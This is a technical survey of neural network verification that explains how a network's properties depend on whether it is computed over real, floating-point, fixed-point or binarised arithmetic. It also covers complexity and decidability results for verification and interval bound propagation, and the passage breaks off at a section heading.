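# Verifying a neural network as a function: real-valued, quantised and binarised representations

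## What it means to verify a network as a function

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Formal verification is the part of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both fields to Alan Turing, who described trainable "unorganized machines" in 1948 and a year later proved that a short factorial routine always terminates with the right answer. Until recently the two fields had little to do with each other, but neural network verification combines them. Someone states a property of a trained network in mathematical terms, and a program called a verifier tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in some set or to find an input in that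 set for which it fails.

Turing could check his routine against the definition of a factorial, but nobody has a definition of "picture of a cat" against which to check an image classifier. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties, for instance that a slight change of brightness doesn't change the label, or that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. These properties concern only the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can treat the network as a mathematical function. Much of the difficulty in the field comes from deciding which function that is.

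### From layers to a specification

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers, each of which computes σ(Ax + b) from an input vector x, where A is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector and σ is an activation function. The most important activation function for verification is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative component with zero. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so a network with layers l₁ to lₖ computes the composition f(x) = lₖ(… l₂(l₁(x)) …). A convolutional layer also fits this definition, but many entries of its matrix A are zero and others share values. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

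Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the whole expression equals the larger of the two inputs. Most networks are harder to interpret. Bollig compares this one with a second network of the same shape, which has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03 and outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). The second network appears to approximate the maximum, but three points are not enough to establish whether it does so in general.

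To ask that properly one needs a specification, which consists of a set P of allowed inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs. The network satisfies the specification if

for every x in P, f(x) is in Q.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give this as the common form of the problem, with P and Q most often described by linear inequalities. Verifiers usually negate the property and look for a counterexample, an x in P for which f(x) lies outside Q. The property holds if there is none. For example, a specification for Bollig's second network could be "for every pair of inputs, the output is within 1 of the larger one". All three listed points are well within that bound. But when the first input is 0 and the second is positive, the output is 0.9972·x₂ + 0.07, so the error grows without limit as x₂ increases. The input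 (0, 1000) is a counterexample because the network returns 997.27, so the specification is false.

Local robustness is the specification that researchers have studied most. For an input c and a distance ε, P is the set of all inputs within ε of c, and Q is the set of outputs that give the same class as c. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the property holds if changing any or all of the 784 pixels by up to 0.1 each never changes the class. Cordeiro and colleagues, among others, instead bound the change in the output vector. Researchers usually draw small regions around known examples, partly because no one has a precise mathematical description of the realistic inputs that users care about. A robustness proof covers only those regions, which may or may not contain the inputs the network later receives.

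Some properties compare two runs. Fairness, in Bollig's formulation, means that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. A small network g is equivalent to a large network f on a set of inputs if both give the same class for every input in the set, so that an engineer could safely swap them. Both properties fit the form above if we replace f with (x, x′) ↦ (f(x), f(x′)) for fairness and with x ↦ (f(x), g(x)) for equivalence.

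### Same function, same properties

The condition "for every x in P, f(x) is in Q" depends only on the function f that the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function therefore either both satisfy the specification or both violate it, even if their weights look unrelated. For example, since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), an engineer can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3 without changing the function over the real numbers. She can also reorder the hidden units, or add a thousand new ones with outgoing weight zero, and the function stays the same.

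*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design principle. VNN-LIB is the common language for writing queries to verifiers. In the new version, a query declares a network's inputs and outputs without referring to its architecture or to the names in the model file, so users can refactor or re-export a model and keep their queries. The standard also lets users name a hidden layer and constrain its values. Such a query concerns more than the network's function, because two networks may compute the same function with different hidden values and by different mechanisms.

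### When the output depends on more than the input

The reduction assumes that the weights are fixed and that the output depends only on the input. Many systems in use violate the second assumption, and the usual fix is to broaden the definition of the input or the output.

Recurrent networks carry a state from one step to the next. For an input sequence of known length n, Albarghouthi unrolls the loop into n copies of the same layers, which gives a network without loops. A proof about the unrolled network applies only to sequences of length n. A claim about sequences of every length concerns a function on infinitely many domains, one for each length, so no single unrolling covers it.

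A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding program usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts. A verifier can still check either of two functions. The first maps the prompt to the probabilities, and the second maps the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling to the text. Proving that the first function gives a bad token a small probability is a weaker guarantee than most users would like, because the program can still draw that token.

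Networks also sit inside larger programs. A model that calls a search engine receives text that no one fixed in advance, and an aircraft controller changes the situation it will measure next. Cordeiro and colleagues split a proof about such a system into three steps. The first proves a property of the network alone, the second shows that this property carries over when the program's input encoding and output decoding are added, and the third shows that the whole program is correct given any component with the carried-over property. The encoding can lead to spurious counterexamples. If a yes/no field enters the network as 0.0 or 1.0, verifiers usually get the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the allowed range, because checking separate cases takes a lot of computation. A counterexample at 0.97 then corresponds to no input that the program could supply. For a controller, the proof must also model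 the state of the world, typically through differential equations.

Hardware can also affect a network's output. With numbers of finite precision, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor adds many partial results in parallel. *DiFR* (2025) explains that for language models the order of addition often depends on how many requests the server is handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the load changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this variation remains even with random sampling switched off, and that if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking and change the text that follows. Engineers can remove much of this variation by using routines whose results do not depend on the batch of requests being processed, provided that the model, software and device stay the same.

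If the order of operations is not fixed, the deployed system can return different outputs for the same input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) handles this by letting the function return the set of all outputs that have a probability above zero in the given environment. The specification then requires that, for every x in P, every member of that set is in Q. This is a clean solution, but the verifier must account for every order of operations that the environment might use.

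### Four kinds of arithmetic

Even a deterministic network with no memory computes different functions under different arithmetics. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) write f for the network and ⟦f⟧ for its interpretation as a function, with a subscript for the arithmetic: ℝ for real numbers, float32 for 32-bit floating point, and int-k for k-bit fixed point. Under their definition, a formal specification always contains one of these interpretations, never f alone.

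Real arithmetic is exact, with no rounding or overflow. In real arithmetic, a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning that the input space divides into regions with flat boundaries and the function is linear inside each region. Most verifiers analyse this real-valued function, mainly because linear programming and related methods work well on piecewise linear functions.

Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a significand times a power of two. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The significand has a 24th bit that isn't stored, because the leading digit of a normal binary number is always 1. Since the significand has a fixed length, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. The gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1, exactly 1 between 2²³ and 2²⁴, and 2 between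 2²⁴ and 2²⁵. Under the standard setting, the machine rounds a result that falls between two neighbours to the nearer one, or to the one whose last bit is 0 if there is a tie. Results beyond roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ overflow to a special value, infinity.

Most quantised networks use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as integers with an agreed scale, as when a shop counts in cents. In the scheme that Henzinger and colleagues formalise, a unit computes the integer sum of weights times inputs plus bias, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. With weights 3 and −2, bias 7, division by 8 and N = 4, the inputs 50 and 20 give a sum of 117, which becomes 14.625 after division and 14 after rounding. If the first input is 60 instead, the sum is 147, which becomes 18 after division and rounding, and 15 after clamping. This clamping is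 called saturation. The alternative is wrap-around, in which a result that is too large reappears at the other end of the range. For example, in signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, adding 1 to 127 gives −128.

In a binarised network, most weights and activations are +1 or −1. The product of two such values is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so a unit can compute its output of +1 or −1 without rounding, by counting agreements and comparing the count with a threshold. Because every value has two states, one can write the network and its specification as a single Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

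The deployed function depends on more than the number format. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers take as input, does not record the order of operations, and that compilers may choose among several algorithms for the same convolution or fuse neighbouring layers to save time. These details are in the low-level code, so *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) verifies the network's plain C implementation.

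### Soundness, completeness and testing

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone, soundness by always answering "unknown" and completeness by always answering "true". Szász and colleagues observe that a more reasonable method is also complete but not sound. It searches heuristically for a counterexample on the deployed network and reports "true" if it finds none. Since a true property has no counterexample, the method confirms every true property, along with an unknown number of false ones. Achieving both soundness and completeness takes computing time, sometimes a great deal.

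Soundness also depends on which function the proofs are about. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-valued function and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one, and they prove that the former does not imply the latter. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve this problem, because even an exact verifier proves properties of the real-valued function, while the deployed program computes a different function.

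One failed test on the deployed program proves that the property is false, but passed tests show only that it holds at the inputs tested. If the program is deterministic and every allowed input is tested, the tests are a proof. This is possible in principle for machine arithmetic because its input sets are finite. A single 8-bit input takes at most 256 runs. The digit images above have 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which gives 256⁷⁸⁴ inputs, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, so testing them all is impossible in practice.

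### One network, three verdicts

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how far the verdict depends on the arithmetic. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Both hidden units have weight 1, and their biases are 1 and 0. The output layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. The specification is that g(x) ≥ 1/2 for every x ≥ 0.

Over the real numbers, if x is at least 0, then x + 1 and x are both non-negative, so ReLU changes neither and g(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The property therefore holds with a margin.

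In single precision it is false. Take x = 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. The neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart from here on, so 2²⁴ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two of them, and the tie rule sends it back down to 2²⁴. The subtraction then gives g(2²⁴) = 0. This is the smallest counterexample. For any smaller x in the format, x + 1 is at most 2²⁴, where neighbours are at most 1 apart, so rounding moves the sum by no more than 1/2 and g(x) cannot drop below 1/2. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ the tie rule sends the sum alternately down and up, and g alternates between 0 and 2. From 2²⁵ onwards the added 1 vanishes every time and g is 0 at every finite input. Counting bit patterns, about two in five of the non-negative finite numbers in single precision are counterexamples. A tester who drew a million inputs between 0 and 1000 would see none of them. (Double precision only postpones the failure,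 to x = 2⁵³.)

Signed 8-bit integers include 128 non-negative inputs, few enough to check by hand. For x from 0 to 126, nothing overflows and g(x) = 1. At x = 127, saturating arithmetic computes 127 + 1 as 127, so g(127) = 0. Wrap-around arithmetic computes 127 + 1 as −128, which ReLU turns into 0, so g(127) = −127. The property fails at one input in both versions, but where the real-valued function gives 1, an output of −127 could do much more damage than an output of 0 in a program that uses it.

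A property can also hold in single precision but fail over the reals. "For every finite x of at least 2²⁵, g(x) is at most 1/2" is true in single precision, but over the reals every such x is a counterexample. A user who ran one of these counterexamples on the deployed program would see no violation. Cordeiro and colleagues report that verifiers have produced counterexamples of this kind on the field's competition benchmarks.

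The rescaling trick matters here too. Over the reals, ⅓·ReLU(3x + 3) − ReLU(x) is the same function as g, so every real-valued proof about one network is a proof about the other. In single precision, with each operation rounded separately, the new network returns 2 at x = 2²⁴, where the old one returned 0. Networks that compute the same function in a given arithmetic have the same properties in that arithmetic, but they can still differ when deployed in another.

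The real-valued proof is still correct and may still be useful. If x never exceeds 1000, adding that limit to P makes the property true in single precision as well, because the rounding errors in that range are tiny. But showing this requires an argument about the deployed function that the real-valued proof does not contain. A claim that g "has been verified" is incomplete unless it specifies the arithmetic.

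Users have often had no way to specify which function they want verified. The first version of VNN-LIB contained no number types, and Roy and colleagues write that many existing verifiers treat the network as a function over the reals. Their second version requires every query to declare a type. A user may still write "real", which the standard defines as explicit permission for an analysis that may be unsound for the program as it runs. A verifier should prove g's specification with the type real, but a sound verifier cannot prove it with float32, because 16,777,216 is a counterexample.

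## Theorems on what can be decided and at what cost

A query to a verifier consists of a network, an arithmetic and a specification. Computability theory studies whether a program can answer all such queries, and complexity theory studies how the time needed to answer them grows with their length. Theorems from both fields apply to every possible verifier, but they concern whole classes of networks, so they support only limited conclusions about any single network.

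### NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps below a fixed power of the length of the query. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The question "Does this network have a counterexample?" appears to be in NP, because the counterexample itself could serve as the certificate. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has a certificate. "Does the property hold?" is the counterexample question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP if the counterexample question is in NP.

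PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs. It includes both NP and coNP, because a program can try every possible certificate one after another in the same memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it is also a member of the class. Most researchers believe that no program solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. They also believe that NP and coNP differ. If so, users of verifiers face an asymmetry: every false property of a ReLU network has a short disproof, but some true properties have no short proof in any format. (Papers often write that "verification is NP-complete" when they mean the search for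 a counterexample.)

### Guessing an activation pattern

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, claimed that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the outputs to look for. To show membership in NP, they argued that one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the result. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The guessed input must have a short description, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues did not show that a network with a counterexample always has one with a short description.

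Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input. For a ReLU unit that receives s and outputs r, the guess "on" adds the constraints s ≥ 0 and r = s, and the guess "off" adds s ≤ 0 and r = 0. Once every unit has a guess, the constraints form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution is a counterexample, and the activation pattern of any counterexample gives a solvable program. The pattern takes one bit per unit, so it is a short certificate. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also recovers the missing bound. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial size, so a network with a counterexample also has one of polynomial size.

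The network g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) from the previous section has two ReLU units and therefore four patterns. The specification was that g(x) ≥ 1/2 for every x ≥ 0, so a counterexample needs x ≥ 0 and an output below 1/2. If both units are on, the output is (x + 1) − x = 1, which is too large. If only the first is on, x must be 0, and the output is again 1. The other two patterns have the first unit off, which requires x ≤ −1 and contradicts x ≥ 0. All four linear programs are therefore infeasible, which proves the property over the reals.

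With n ReLU units, this method needs up to 2ⁿ linear programs, which is about a million for 20 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Sälzer and Lange deduce that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and linear units the network has.

### Translating 3SAT into a network

To prove hardness, one has to show that a fast verifier would also solve some problem that researchers already know to be NP-hard. The usual choice is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all clauses at once. An example with three clauses is

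(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula out of small parts called gadgets:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

When every input is 0 or 1, the or-gadget returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query is whether some input to the network makes the sum equal the number of clauses, here 3. Some of these units have no ReLU, but two units with ReLUs can replace each of them, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

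So far, the construction works only if every input is 0 or 1. A network over the reals also accepts 1/2, and if all four inputs are 1/2, every clause adds up to 1.5 and every or-gadget returns 1. The query would then succeed for every formula, satisfiable or not. Linear constraints that allow every 0/1 input can't exclude this case, because a set defined by linear inequalities contains the midpoint of any two of its points.

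The network itself therefore has to force each input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used the gadget ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange showed that this excludes nothing, since every x between 0 and 1 gives an output in that range. At x = 1/2, for instance, the output is 0. Their replacement is

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

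The first two terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so bool(x) is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. If the query also demands that every bool-gadget return 0, it has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (Katz and colleagues later published a different repair of this half of the proof, but according to Sälzer and Lange their argument for membership in NP kept its gap.)

The problem is just as hard in the worst case if the verifier tolerates small errors in these output values. Suppose the query allows each bool-gadget to be off by 0.1 and requires only that the clause sum exceed the number of clauses minus 1/2. The inputs still lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and a false clause contributes at most 0.3, so the query still succeeds only for satisfiable formulas.

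### Small networks and small regions

The networks in this proof have few layers, but one might still hope that a simpler architecture makes the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange's 2021 paper rules out the most natural candidate, a network with one hidden layer and one output. For inputs between 0 and 1, let the network compute

y = (sum over variables of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms)),

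where two ReLU units compute each absolute value. With v variables, the first sum is at most v/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative and is 0 only if every clause is true. The query "is there an input with y = v/2?" is thus 3SAT again. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, which can be −1, 0 and 1, so coarse weights alone don't help either.

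Restricting a network to one output is less limiting than it seems. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* how to turn any linear conditions on the outputs, combined with "and", "or" and "not", into a single number that a larger network computes. For example, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0. The larger network needs only a constant number of extra units for each part of the specification, plus one extra input to handle strict inequalities.

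Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output of a network with one hidden layer and one output stays at or below a threshold t for every allowed input. This holds for any threshold and any set of allowed inputs with some interior. They describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their paper, overlooking Sälzer and Lange's theorem for inputs between 0 and 1, but the extension to any such set and any threshold is new.

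Froese and colleagues start their proof from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. It is hard to decide whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and outputs the sum of weight × |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. If one group gets the input 1 and the other gets 0, the output is the total weight between them. The proof shows that if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive for some such split. The network has no biases, so halving the input halves the output. A positive output anywhere therefore implies positive outputs arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding biases can move the origin to any point in the region. Verifying local robustness therefore remains hard in the worst case even when ε is tiny.

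The problem is easier when the network has few inputs. For the bias-free network with m hidden units and d inputs, it is enough to check about 2·mᵈ⁻¹ directions, which is polynomial in m if d is fixed. With 100 hidden units and 5 inputs, that is about 200 million directions, but an image of 784 pixels would require far too many to check.

Froese and colleagues also settle the complexity of two questions that don't have the usual form of a specification. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs is coNP-complete. Their algorithm takes time proportional to (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs to the layer, so the running time again depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of units. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can output every real number is NP-complete.

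### What hardness implies for trained networks

All of these proofs construct networks from formulas or graphs rather than by training. NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no program answers every query in polynomial time. The theorems don't refer to training, so they leave open whether a program could quickly verify nearly every trained network or whether trained networks are among the worst cases. They also don't establish how long any single network takes to verify, because "polynomial" describes how time grows over an infinite family of queries. Experience with 3SAT, which is also NP-hard, is a reason not to be too pessimistic. Engineers use SAT solvers every day on very large formulas from chip design, although the same solvers can't solve some formulas with a few hundred variables in a practical amount of time.

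Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks for which the problem is polynomial. Their corollary points to one place to look, because only units that can switch between on and off inside the allowed region contribute to the 2ⁿ patterns. If a verifier can show that all but 20 units stay in one state throughout a small region, about a million linear programs are enough, even if the network has 100,000 units. Whether trained networks have so few undecided units is an empirical question. The sections on solver experiments report how long verifiers take.

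### Finite arithmetic and the PSPACE result

The theorems so far concern the real-valued function. For the deployed function, the most cited result is from Henzinger and colleagues, who proved that verifying a quantised network against a bit-vector specification is PSPACE-hard. Verification over the reals with linear specifications is NP-complete, so they concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify, and that this partly explains why tools for them could handle only smaller networks. Isac and colleagues likewise describe a big gap in complexity between quantised networks and ideal ones, but the proof by Henzinger and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion.

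A bit-vector specification treats a number as a row of bits and can apply "and", "or" and "not" at every position. For example, it can require an output to be even, which a list of linear inequalities cannot do. The hardness proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into queries with such specifications. Deciding whether these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. One such formula is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of the two is true". We can show that it is true by listing a suitable y for each x (1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1), but with k "for every" variables, such a list has 2ᵏ entries.

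Henzinger and colleagues store the whole list in one number that is 2ᵏ bits wide, which is 2 bits in the example. One part of the network always outputs 01, which lists the possible values of x, and another part outputs its input unchanged as y. The specification evaluates "exactly one is true" at each position and requires the result 11. The input 10 gives this result, so the formula is true. The extra power comes from checking all cases at once with one bitwise operation.

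Writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits, so a short query can specify a network whose numbers are 2ᵏ bits long. A formula with 300 "for every" variables leads to a network whose numbers have more bits than the observable universe has atoms, which is unlike any 8-bit network.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, preprint, May 2026) distinguishes networks whose weights are already in the finite format from networks with exact rational weights and a separate instruction such as "run this in fixed point with 16 bits". The table gives the complexity of finding a counterexample in each case.

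| Network and arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Rational weights, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, separate width, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate width, floating point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
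| Rational weights, separate width, general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

If the weights are already quantised, the query contains them at full width, so it is at least as long as the numbers the network computes with. One can then guess an input, run the network and check the result in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues gave this argument for real-valued networks, where it was incomplete. It is correct for quantised networks because the format limits the number of bits in an input.

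The complexity therefore rises to PSPACE only when specifications operate on individual bits and the query also states the width as a separate binary number. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in their introduction to the richer specifications, not to quantisation. Their table is more precise, since it lists verification against bit-vector specifications as still NP-complete for networks that are already quantised. They defend the separate width as realistic because an imported model may come with a recommended number of bits. But real widths are small, such as 8, 16 or 32, so how the query writes them makes no practical difference.

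The results for linear specifications with a separate width assume that quantising the network takes polynomial time. A weight of 1/3 written out to 2ᵏ bits is exponentially long, so the assumption excludes some queries that the problem's definition allows. The exclusion doesn't affect networks at ordinary widths.

For the PSPACE upper bounds, Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that reads all numbers in parallel, one bit at a time, starting from the lowest bit. It only has to store a carry to check an addition, so its memory stays small even if the numbers are exponentially long. Floating-point addition first shifts one number by the difference between the two exponents, so the automaton must also store the bits in between. If the exponent has a constant width, the shift has a fixed limit and the method still works. Formats of different lengths can have the same exponent width,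 as the 16-bit format bfloat16 and single precision do. For general floating point, nobody knows whether PSPACE is enough.

### The same class, but a different kind of difficulty

For the most common query, a quantised network with a linear specification, the table lists verification as NP-complete, the same as for real-valued networks. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing real-valued solvers. NP-completeness does not establish this. NP-complete problems translate into one another in polynomial time, but the translation can be slow and can destroy the structure that a solver relies on.

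A network without ReLU units illustrates this. For the three-clause formula above, the network outputs one number per clause, the sum of the clause's three terms. The query restricts the inputs to between 0 and 1 and asks for every output to be at least 1. In integer arithmetic the inputs can only be 0 or 1, so the query is exactly 3SAT, with no bool-gadget, rounding or overflow. Deciding such queries is therefore NP-hard for a single linear layer. Over the reals the same query is a linear program, and setting every input to 1/2 satisfies it.

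Over the reals, the difficulty comes from the ReLU units, and the rest of the problem is easy given the activation pattern. In integer arithmetic, a search over whole numbers remains even when the pattern is given. Henzinger and colleagues observe that rounding in fixed point turns the activation function into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so methods based on linear programming lose most of their advantage. This may well make quantised verification harder in practice, even though the PSPACE theorem doesn't show that it is.

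### Questions that may have no algorithm

A property is decidable if a program can always determine in finite time whether it holds. For a deployed network with a fixed number format and input size, a program can do this by testing every possible input, though possibly slowly. The real-valued function has infinitely many possible inputs, and whether its properties are decidable depends on the activation function. They are decidable for ReLU networks, because these have finitely many activation patterns and one can solve a linear program for each.

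Nobody knows whether queries about sigmoid networks are decidable. The sigmoid function, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), was once the standard activation function, and a query about a network that uses it is a statement about real numbers involving the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable. He also asked whether they remain decidable when one adds the exponential function, which has been an open problem since the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that they remain decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

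Isac and colleagues prove that Tarski's problem is equivalent to the decidability of verification for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a rare activation function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). One direction is fairly direct, since one can write each of these functions in terms of the exponential. For the other direction, they have to express multiplication in terms of activation functions. They get it from logarithms, because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and they get the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 from the identity

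sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

A query can express an inverse function through a constraint such as sigmoid(a) = x, where a is the unknown. The argument needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues list removing this requirement as future work. If Tarski's problem turned out to be undecidable, exact verification would be impossible for networks that use the four functions together, but it might still be decidable for networks with only sigmoid units. They cite an earlier result that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

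Verification becomes decidable if the user accepts a small error ε in the output. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem is then NP-complete for any activation function with a bounded slope, such as sigmoid or tanh. The output of such a network changes by less than ε between neighbouring points of a fine enough grid, so checking the grid points is enough. The cases that may be undecidable are those in which the output touches the boundary of the acceptable set.

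For some architectures the exact problem is undecidable because the input can be arbitrarily large. Graph networks, for example, accept graphs with any number of vertices. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2023) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some graph makes a given graph-classifying network produce an output in a specified set. It also shows that verification is decidable for networks that classify single vertices if the number of neighbours per vertex has a known limit. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves a similar undecidability result for transformer encoders that read texts of any length and compute exactly.

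Fixed precision changes the result for transformers because attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, can distinguish much less when its numbers have a fixed width. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem then becomes decidable, though in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard. There are still infinitely many possible texts unless the system also limits their length, as deployed language models do. With that limit, the function is finite and enumeration works in principle. The deployed function is therefore often easier than the real-valued one as far as decidability is concerned.

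### Networks that are easy to verify

Although the hardness theorems show that some networks are hard to verify, other theorems show that almost any task has networks that are easy to verify. These theorems concern interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, in which a verifier computes lower and upper limits for each unit from the limits of the units before it. This takes little more time than running the network twice, but it ignores how the units depend on one another. For example, if g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) and x is between 0 and 1000, the first unit lies between 1 and 1001 and the second between 0 and 1000. The method therefore concludes that the output lies between −999 and 1001, although it is always 1.

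Now consider a second network,

h(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)).

Over the reals, h and g are the same function, but h is much easier to verify. Both are 0 up to x = −1, rise to 1 at x = 0 and stay there. For x between 0 and 1000, interval propagation gives exactly 0 for h's inner ReLU and exactly 1 for its output, which proves the property immediately. Unlike g, h also satisfies the specification in single precision and in signed 8-bit integers, because it never adds 1 to a large number.

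Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which interval propagation, on any box of inputs, computes limits within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend this to a wide class of activation functions that includes the sigmoid. Interval propagation can therefore prove properties that hold with a margin for these particular sigmoid networks, even though nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks in general.

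Both theorems assume exact arithmetic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a version for networks that compute in floating point, which is stronger in that it needs no tolerance. For a target function rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a network for which interval propagation returns the target's exact minimum and maximum on every box. This is possible partly because rounding is non-linear, whereas over the reals a network without activation functions can compute only a linear function plus a constant. The theorem also implies that programs using only floating-point addition and multiplication can compute everything that a terminating floating-point program can.

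These theorems show that suitable weights exist, and their proofs construct the weights from a target function that is already known. Training instead adjusts weights to reduce error on examples, and the theorems do not imply that it will arrive at a network like h when one like g fits the examples equally well. The constructed networks can also be enormous. In the construction by Wang and colleagues, the network grows exponentially with the size of the region it covers. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can build such networks in general, even if it starts from a network that is already robust but hard to verify.

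## Solver experiments on real-valued networks

The hardness theorems do not establish how long it takes to verify a network trained for a practical task. Researchers test this by running verifiers on such networks and counting how many properties each verifier proves or disproves within a time limit. The leading verifiers mostly combine a few techniques, which can be tried by hand on the small network g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). The property to verify is that g(x) ≥ −1/2 for every input x from −1 to 1. Over the reals, it holds with a margin of 1/2, since g is never negative.

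### Encoding a ReLU exactly

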